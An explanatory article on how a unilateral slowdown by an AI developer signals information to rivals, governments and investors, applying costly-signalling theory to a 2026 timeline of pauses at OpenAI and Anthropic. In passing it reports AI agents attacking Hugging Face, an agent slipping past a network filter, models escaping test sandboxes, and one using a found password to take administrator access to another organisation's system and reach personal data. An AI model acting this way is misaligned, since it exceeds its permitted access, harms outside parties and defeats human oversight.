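# What a slowdown by one AI developer signals to rivals and governments

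## How slowing down can carry information

A unilateral slowdown in AI development is one developer's decision to delay, restrict or stop part of its work while others continue, when no agreement or order requires it. The slowdown is a pause if a specified activity, such as a training run, stops completely for a time. Most of the interest is in frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability so far, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

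A decision to slow down changes what a company builds and when. It may also change what others believe, because a developer knows things about its own models that outsiders don't, and an expensive choice can hint at them. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader pointed to several costly things Anthropic was doing at once. Another asked whether there was any way to know that this was not "safety-washing", a show of caution for appearance's sake. Both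 readers had little evidence beyond Amodei's own account.

### What outsiders can see

Slowdowns take at least five forms, and Anthropic had adopted or promised all of them by the end of November 2026.

A held-back release is the easiest kind of slowdown to notice, since customers are waiting for the product. OpenAI's halt to the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September made the news, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists it among the year's events. But a company with many products can hold one back without leaving an obvious gap. Anthropic kept some newer models from general release until it had better tools for detecting misuse, but as the technology blog Tech Trenches noted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, it also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November.

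A delayed training run is much harder to detect. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Watching the company's computers would not settle the matter either. The sceptical commenter on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on the later stages of training anyway.

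Restrictions on a model's internal use are just as hidden. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model while it ran more tests and strengthened monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The delay took nothing away from customers because they had no access to the model.

Moving staff to safety work is easier for outsiders to detect, because the people who move can talk about it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first reassigned dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and then began to move more than 100 others, some of them senior technical leaders. An outsider who hears about these moves may still not know how much the research those employees left has slowed.

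In the newest form of slowdown, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slightly slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps to the rule, but an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could in principle do so.

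Outsiders may notice a held-back release, and word of a staff move may leak, but they learn of other forms of slowdown mainly because the company tells them. A training delay may be very expensive, but the public only hears a statement about it, which is easy to make.

### Who is watching

People with different questions learn different things from the same news. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers might show good intentions, uses the term "contextuality" to mean that one signal can have different meanings depending on context or perspective.

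Rival developers want to know how much ground they can gain from a slowdown, and whether the reason for it applies to their own models. Amodei plainly had them in mind. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which comes close to telling rivals how much they would gain from the delay.

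The developer's own government wants to know whether there is a danger that calls for new rules, and whether it can trust the company's account of that danger. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in a 2023 brief that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and that their motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. Amodei's essay announced the delay and outlined the law he wants Congress to pass. Lotz observed in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for restrictions were growing. An official reading the essay has to decide whether the delay is evidence that the law is needed or a way of promoting it.

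Foreign governments want to know how close American companies are to a decisive advance, and whether talk of restraint is sincere. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. Within two weeks a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai responded with *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The centre read the report as a call for the world's major laboratories to slow down or pause, and noted that the call came days after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion.

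Investors want to know what caution will cost them. They learned of the training delay five weeks before the essay appeared, from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. The prospectus listed the delay among its risk factors and warned that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean that Anthropic would not pace frontier development alone and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The same delay was presented to the public as an example of responsibility. Members of the public mostly want to know whether the technology endangers them and whom to believe about it, and they are the audience least able to find out for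 themselves.

### When an action is believable

Economists use the term "private information" for what one party knows and others do not. A frontier developer has a great deal of it, including test results, security holes and forecasts of what its next model will do. It may publish hundreds of pages on these subjects, but it still chooses what goes into them. Amodei conceded this in an earlier essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

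A signal is an action or statement from which observers infer something that only the actor knows. Many signals are cheap talk, statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. A reckless company can declare that safety comes first as easily as a careful one can, so listeners learn nothing from the declaration. A costly signal is one that would not be worth sending if what it conveys were untrue, because the sender would lose too much.

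The standard account of how this works comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers can see how much education an applicant has but not how able the applicant is. Suppose that able applicants are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1, and that education teaches nothing useful. An amount *y* of education costs an able applicant *y*/2 in effort and money, and costs the others *y*. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached a required level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching that level raises pay by 1. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only able applicants find it worth meeting, so a diploma reveals ability even though the course taught nothing. Employers learn nothing if the requirement is 0.5, because everyone meets it, or if it is 3, because nobody does.

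In general, let *b* be the benefit of being believed. The signal separates the two types only if

$$c_{\text{true}} < b < c_{\text{false}}$$

where the outer terms are the cost of sending the signal for someone of whom the claim is true and for someone of whom it is false. The difference between the two costs does the work. *Hidden Characteristics III*, a set of lecture notes on signalling, gives this as the necessary condition: the signal must cost the low-quality type more. If an action costs both types the same, no value of *b* fits between the two costs, and the action conveys nothing however ruinous it is.

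Suppose two AI companies are each considering a six-week delay. One has found a danger in its next model, while the other has found nothing and only wants to look careful. Either company would lose 10 in revenue and lead by delaying, but the first would also avoid an accident or theft that would have lost it 6 on average, so its net loss is only 4. If a reputation for care is worth 7, only the company that has found a danger will delay, and observers are right to take the delay as a warning. If the reputation is worth 12, both companies will delay, and observers can infer nothing. If it is worth 3, neither will delay, despite the danger one of them has found.

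Real cases differ from this example in ways that mostly weaken the signal. The figure of 6 counts only harm to the company itself. Much of the harm people fear from advanced AI would fall on others, and unless the company gives weight to that harm, the gap between the two losses shrinks and observers learn less from a delay. Observers also can't see how much the company loses by delaying. A company with no training run ready to start loses almost nothing by postponing one, which is what the sceptical commenter on LessWrong suspected. A company may also have had less choice than it appears to. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes a real short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, but that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

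Outsiders also can't easily measure how much a developer gains from looking careful. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced index funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay.

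### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by immediately spending money it can't recover whatever happens next, for example on a troop mobilisation. Or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment, which does it little harm unless it later backs down and its citizens punish it.

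Anthropic's slowdown combined a sunk cost with tied hands. The sunk cost is the weeks lost to the delay. The tied-hands element is Amodei's public statement, which Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Employees, recruits and customers who chose the company for its caution could punish it for breaking its word. But Anthropic decides what counts as satisfied, so it is hard to see how anyone could catch it backing down. The prospectus is more binding on one point, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. That is why even Tech Trenches, which has little good to say about the company's motives, accepts that Anthropic really did move something.

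A single action can both sink costs and tie hands. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Branislav Slantchev (2005) argued that mobilising an army costs money regardless of the outcome and also raises the chance of winning, which makes a later decision to fight more attractive. Moving more than 100 employees to safety work is similar in that Anthropic pays for it now and has fewer people left to race with afterwards. In Slantchev's model, however, bluffing becomes possible when an action does both. An insincere actor may find the expensive gesture worth making, so the expense does not prove sincerity.

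### The information effect and the lead effect

A slowdown by one developer can have both a lead effect and an information effect. The lead effect is the change in who is ahead, or by how much, that happens even if nobody learns of the slowdown. Suppose a developer is twelve weeks ahead of its nearest rival and secretly delays its next model by six weeks. The rival carries on as before and ends up only six weeks behind. The information effect is the change in others' behaviour that comes from what they learn. If the developer announces the delay, the rival's managers may conclude that models of this kind are dangerous and add a month of tests, or they may equally conclude that a breakthrough is close and buy more computing power. An announcement could produce either response even if there were no delay, provided that the rival believed it.

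The lead effect and the information effect are easy to confuse. The common complaint that a company which slows down merely lets its competitors catch up is about the lead effect, and would apply even if the slowdown stayed secret. There are three main views of the information effect. The warning view is that a visible pause alerts governments and other developers to a danger and makes oversight or similar caution more likely. The racing view is that rivals and foreign states infer from the pause that something powerful is within reach, and speed up. The sceptical view is that outsiders learn little from the pause, because they cannot check what the company stopped, why it stopped or what it gave up by stopping.

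## The slowdowns of 2026 and when outsiders learned of them

Outsiders can react to a slowdown only once they hear of it, which in 2026 was often weeks after the developer acted. The table lists the year's main slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly in the order they began. Several involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives.

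| Developer | What it stopped | When it began | When and how it became public | Reason given | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February | April, when Anthropic announced the model and opened limited access; Amodei gave the February date in October | Too risky for the public, above all for cybersecurity | June |
| OpenAI | Internal use of a long-horizon model | Before 20 July | 20 July, in a disclosure by OpenAI | — | Before 20 July |
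| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and some reinforcement learning | 23 July (evaluations) | 31 August, in a company post | Models had broken into outside systems during tests | Training resumed after several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | After 20 July | 18 August, in an announcement by OpenAI | Its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face | After two weeks |
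| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | By 18 August | 18 August, in the same announcement | The same attack | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and other work with its most capable models | After an incident on 20 September | By 25 September, in a report by OpenAI | An agent got round network controls during training | Unclear; OpenAI made resumption depend on new safeguards |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | By 28 September | 28 September, in a newspaper report | The model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in tests | Open |
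| Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model | November, the original start | 26 October, in the share prospectus; 30 November, in Amodei's essay | Protection against theft; the essay added alignment | Planned for January 2027, with a possible extension |

The time it took outsiders to learn of a slowdown ranged from less than a week in September to about two months for Claude Mythos. The exception is Anthropic's pretraining delay, which the company disclosed before the month the run would have started.

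### Claude Mythos, February to June

In the longest of these slowdowns, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April but gave only limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, described it as the first model the company had publicly judged too risky for public release. The main worry was hacking. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", with possible disruption of the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day it was announced.

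In April outsiders knew that Mythos existed and that most of them could not use it, but not how long Anthropic had been holding it back. They learned this in October, four months after the hold ended, when Amodei wrote on X that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anyone estimating in April how much Anthropic was giving up by waiting would have missed the first two months. Amodei's statement is still the only evidence for the February date.

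The publicity a slowdown received depended little on its length. Tech Trenches pointed out that a four-month hold on Mythos got a defensive post on X long afterwards, while a six-week delay in November came with a legislative programme and a day of headlines.

### The pauses of July and August

On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face the week before. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI describes the attack in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Also on 20 July, it disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-horizon model, one designed to work on a task for a long time without help. The pause had already ended, so rivals and officials could not respond while it lasted.

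The attack on Hugging Face led to a larger slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Some coverage made this slowdown sound broader than it was. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in "frontier training efforts" and a shift of resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment where developers test models. But a company can stop reinforcement learning and continue pretraining, so a rival who read only the headline could have concluded that OpenAI had stopped much more than it announced.

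Anthropic had stopped some of its own work before OpenAI's announcement, but outsiders did not yet know. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and told the public 39 days later, on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

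Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading laboratory to reveal a temporary training pause over attacks by rogue agents. Anthropic did announce second, but its halt to evaluations began 26 days before OpenAI's announcement. To someone following the news, Anthropic would have appeared to copy OpenAI. The dates of the companies' actions don't establish which acted first or whether either knew what the other was doing.

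Accounts also differ on what led Anthropic to stop. Nolan traced the training pause to two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. According to NDTV, the October prospectus described four models that escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model kept working at an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, where it changed settings and reached an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

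NDTV called these failures previously undisclosed, which is hard to reconcile with the incidents reported in July. The prospectus may have added new cases or only more detail about known ones.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's next pause was wider, and the public learned of it sooner. In a report released no later than 25 September, the company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training, and tool use means letting the model act through other software, such as a web browser.

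That sentence can be read two ways. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have continued any training that involved no tools. If it applies only to inference, all other training of these models had to stop. Press reports generally said that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, which fits the second reading better, but the wording allows either.

News agencies disagreed about what triggered OpenAI's pause. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the cause was an incident on 20 September in which an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the other work. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government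 websites.

The Press Trust of India's version is more reliable on the immediate cause, since it follows OpenAI's own report and gives the day the agent got out and how it did so. The other version probably arose partly because OpenAI had disclosed the probing of government sites only hours before news of the pause, so the two stories reached readers together. The earlier incidents may still have made the company more willing to stop when the next one came.

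OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot tell when that will happen or whether it already has. Writing about Anthropic's prospectus after 26 October, Mowshowitz already treated version 6.2 of OpenAI's Astra and Sol models as Anthropic's next competition. He evidently expected OpenAI to keep producing new models, but this does not show whether the company had restarted the work it stopped.

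Days later, on 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. As Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model sometimes did more in internal tests than its operators had permitted. A similar fault led to the September pause, which stopped work inside the company rather than keeping a product from customers.

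### Anthropic's disclosure to investors

The delay of Anthropic's next pretraining run first became public in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic described the decision as recent and put the delay at "more than a month". The delay was meant to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. NDTV also reported concern about the theft of other intellectual property. Press reports of the filing gave no calendar dates for the delay.

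Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus's risk factors, about 94 pages warning investors what could go wrong. Besides warning that it could fall behind competitors, Anthropic noted that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. It warned investors that these duties could conflict with its financial performance.

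Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic described a business that depends on speed. Mowshowitz reads its core plan as recursive self-improvement, and its expectation as losing to rivals if it does not achieve this. He concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. The pretraining delay is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, since no rival had agreed to match it. An investor could reasonably have taken the delay for a one-off security expense, with no bearing on how fast Anthropic meant to go afterwards.

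Some readers of the news would also have misunderstood the timing. NDTV's report began by saying that Anthropic had "paused training" of its next flagship model for more than a month, which suggested that a run had stopped and the month had already passed. If the dates Amodei later gave are correct, the run was not due to start until November, so on 26 October Anthropic had postponed a run that had not begun. That makes it a slowdown but not a pause. The news also spread slowly, with EconoTimes reporting the delay on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

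### The terms Amodei announced

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei replaced "more than a month" with "at least six weeks, from November to January". The named months alone would allow a delay of anywhere from under five weeks (if the start moved from 30 November to 1 January) to thirteen weeks (from 1 November to 31 January). Six weeks is therefore a minimum, even before any extension in January.

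The stated purpose had also grown beyond the reason reported from the prospectus, which was protection against theft. In the essay, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

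Security and alignment work both have practical reasons to come before pretraining. A new model's weights take shape during pretraining, so a thief would have something to steal from the first weeks of the run. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is reviewing its pretraining data as part of the alignment work. Changes to that data help most when they are made before the model learns from it.

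Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was replacing outside suppliers' software with its own where it could, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Mynavi News added that the company had begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. These details make the security reason more specific but do not explain why the work needed six weeks.

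According to Lotz, Amodei said that the delay was not a response to any security incident, or to a credible concern about one. He called it a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", a phrase the Associated Press also quoted. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. Profile noted that the essay also discussed models getting out of control. The year's incidents may have helped persuade him that the whole field was moving too fast, even if none of them led directly to the November decision.

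Much of Anthropic's work continued. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reported that the delay applied to the pretraining of one model, not to all research and development, and Rojas noted that customers kept access to the current models. In a footnote reported by Profile, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. The next model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late even if its pretraining starts six weeks late, though Amodei did not estimate how much time would be recovered.

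An independent estimate gives some idea of how much progress Anthropic could make in six weeks. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, had researchers inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the Associated Press and Tech Trenches. At that rate, six weeks of progress would have taken about twelve weeks a year earlier, or eight to eighteen weeks across METR's range. The comparison is rough because well-specified tasks are only part of AI development, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

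Amodei called the company's measures a demonstration of its belief in the law he was proposing, and first steps towards following it voluntarily. He did not present the delay as a step towards stopping. He wrote in the same essay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Some headlines blurred the difference between delaying and stopping. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), for example, announced in its full headline that Anthropic had halted its next model.

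Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models is the clearest link to the proposed law. The wait, which is a trial, is meant to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Safety and security research is exempt, but only once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, Mynavi News reported. Amodei compared the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Freedom Bunker reported, and asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long, and only Anthropic can extend it.

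Reports differ on which models Anthropic's hold on general releases covered. Freedom Bunker wrote that new frontier releases were on hold, while Tech Trenches described a hold on some newer models. The narrower description fits the record better, because the new versions of Fable and Mythos came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

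## The case that a visible pause alerts governments and rivals

For much of 2026, leading AI developers asked others to slow the field down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow the race on their own and urged governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) gave the usual explanation that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors.

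People who hold the warning view think the companies should stop building before they ask for rules. An official has little reason to treat the danger as urgent while the company describing it keeps building. If the company had already stopped, its request would be much harder to ignore.

### From one company's loss to a wider slowdown

The argument depends on a company giving up a lot of something it plainly wants, such as months of progress in a close race. Anthropic's November delay was probably too small a loss. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. The group thought this figure slightly too low. Most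 headlines were about that delay, but the group estimated that the 14-day waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

A large loss can work as a costly signal. Companies do withdraw profitable products, but usually after injuries, lawsuits or an order from a regulator. A developer that stops its most valuable work without any of these probably believes its own warnings. It could still be wrong, so officials also need to know whether the danger is real.

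A pause by the leading AI company makes it easier for officials to defend restrictions on the industry. A minister who restricts an industry that insists it is safe will take the blame for lost jobs and investment. If the leading company has already stopped, the minister can point to that decision, and opponents have to explain why they know better than the people who built the models.

A visible pause puts pressure on rivals in two ways. Any rival that said it would stop if others did can be asked to keep its word. Rivals also compete for the same employees, as in Amodei's "Race to the Top". When recruits tell Amodei they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that the leading company has the most influence on the others. If Anthropic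 paused long enough to lose its lead, it would therefore lose some of this influence too.

### Two imagined pauses

Two posts on the discussion forum LessWrong describe what such a pause might lead to. The earlier one, from the start of April 2026, is a fictional news report. It opens with a note that Anthropic had given no sign of planning a pause.

In the story, Anthropic stops training new Claude models, keeps selling the existing ones and gives no date for resuming. Its only official explanation is that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. Shares in AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in two days, Anthropic loses perhaps $150–250 billion in value, and its stock market listing is on hold. Governments respond almost as quickly. A bill to halt data centre construction gains eight sponsors in Congress, five countries call for emergency negotiations,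 and China's foreign ministry expresses deep concern. Republicans who were already worried about AI find it easier to disagree with the White House. The rivals do much less, and none of them pauses. The fictional OpenAI praises Anthropic and offers jobs to its staff, Google DeepMind asks to hear more about the risks, and the head of xAI makes a joke.

The later post, from June 2026, is a serious proposal, though its author called the scenario highly speculative. It responds to Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement, and the author took Anthropic's position to be that a pause was needed but that it could not pause alone. Under the proposal, Anthropic would stop all capabilities work for three months and put all its resources into safety. It would let outsiders verify the pause, state publicly that there was now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and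 ask the other developers to stop and join the safety work.

This author expected much more from rivals. The pause would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had said they would stop if others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might carry on, but they were unlikely to catch up in three months. Politicians would see that the race was dangerous, and the pause might even lead to talks with China, whose government had shown some willingness to regulate AI.

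The author cited Claude Mythos as a precedent. After Anthropic withheld the model, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute. The author thought the decision to withhold Mythos contributed more to the reaction than the model's hacking skills did. Anthropic withheld the model because of those skills, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The posts also differ on how investors would react. The June author doubted that a pause would hurt Anthropic's listing, since the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for any lawful purpose seemed to have helped it more than it hurt. A commenter replied that it was easy to imagine beforehand that the Pentagon dispute might not hurt revenue, but much harder to imagine that of a halt to all work on better models. If the author is right, the plan has a different problem, because officials would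 learn less from a pause that investors reward. The fictional pause is a clearer warning, since hardly any company would accept the losses it involves just to look careful.

Another objection in the June thread was that Anthropic could pause only once, and that its pause was very unlikely to spread worldwide. The author accepted that the outcome was uncertain but asked what the alternative was, since it seemed implausible that Anthropic would solve alignment in time and nobody else could.

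### What Altman and Hassabis said

The June proposal depends on Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind having said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Their actual statements were weaker than such a conditional commitment, which is a promise to slow down if named others do too.

Hassabis came closest, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would "advocate for" a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. He answered "I think so", according to the passage from Robert Wright's newsletter reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), then described his old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared human-level AI. This was a mild answer to a hypothetical question, and he agreed only to advocate a pause if every other large company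 was willing.

His other statements call for everyone to slow down together. He refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month moratorium, saying that only the signatories would have stopped and asking who would have monitored them. Semafor later reported his proposal for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. Under the proposal, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light.

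Altman's conditions mostly concern OpenAI's own judgement. In an April 2026 blog post, he wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". An organiser who had led a protest outside the company a month earlier shared this online, saying that Altman "asserts" a pause might be necessary. Readers objected that Altman had not mentioned a pause, and the organiser withdrew the word.

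When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. In September he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In its fullest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for shared standards and complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable ones. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. None of these statements commits OpenAI to stop because a rival has stopped.

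If Anthropic paused tomorrow, neither Hassabis nor Altman would have to do anything. Hassabis could point out that other companies were still training models, and Altman could say that OpenAI's safety work was keeping up. Anthropic had said much the same about itself days before OpenAI's August announcement, insisting that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. A pause would still make both men answer an awkward question in public, which is probably what the June author meant by pressure.

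Whether one developer's pause spreads to its rivals depends as much on the terms of their promises as on their sincerity. Suppose each of five developers promises to stop if all the others do, and one stops. The other four carry on without breaking their promises, because each still has three rivals running. But if one of the four had promised to stop after one rival did, another after two, another after three and the last after four, the same pause would stop all five. The most important promise is to stop after a single rival does, and neither Altman nor Hassabis has made it. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's pledge of June 2026 one "that never has to be kept" because it applied only if every rival did the same.

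### Pausing to convince China

The AI Futures Project makes a related argument about governments. Responding to Amodei's November essay, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

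The case for pausing before the talks depends on how China sees American proposals. A country that asks its competitor to slow down while it stays in front seems to be protecting its lead. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal in roughly those terms, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the United States stopped first, it would already be making the sacrifice it wanted China to make. The threat to resume reduces that sacrifice, which makes the pause somewhat less convincing, but it also gives China a reason to negotiate.

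The AI Futures Project has a national pause in mind. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction, and suggests starting with domestic regulation and expanding it into international coordination. A single company can't do this, because it has no authority to negotiate with the Chinese government or to hold back its American competitors. Chinese officials who saw Anthropic stop would also see OpenAI and Google continuing. They might conclude that Anthropic was frightened, but they would learn nothing about whether the US government was ready to make a deal.

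A national pause would also slow Chinese developers directly, because they learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow the American ones. The article considers limits on computing power and longer waits before release, rather than a full stop, and concludes that slowing down threatens the American lead less than many people think. That conclusion makes a national slowdown easier to defend at home, but it may make the slowdown less persuasive abroad, because a Chinese official who accepted those figures would see that the United States was giving up less than it appeared to.

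Convincing rivals that a pause is serious may not be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has warned that Beijing is extremely sceptical of arms control, and that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A strategist who believes this could accept that an American pause was sincere and still see it as a mistake to exploit. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore also be ready to threaten it.

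### A pause that leaves people asking why

The sharpest criticism of the warning view came in replies to the fictional news report. The reporter in the story writes that the glaring question is why Anthropic has stopped. One commenter replied that the pause has failed if people are asking why.

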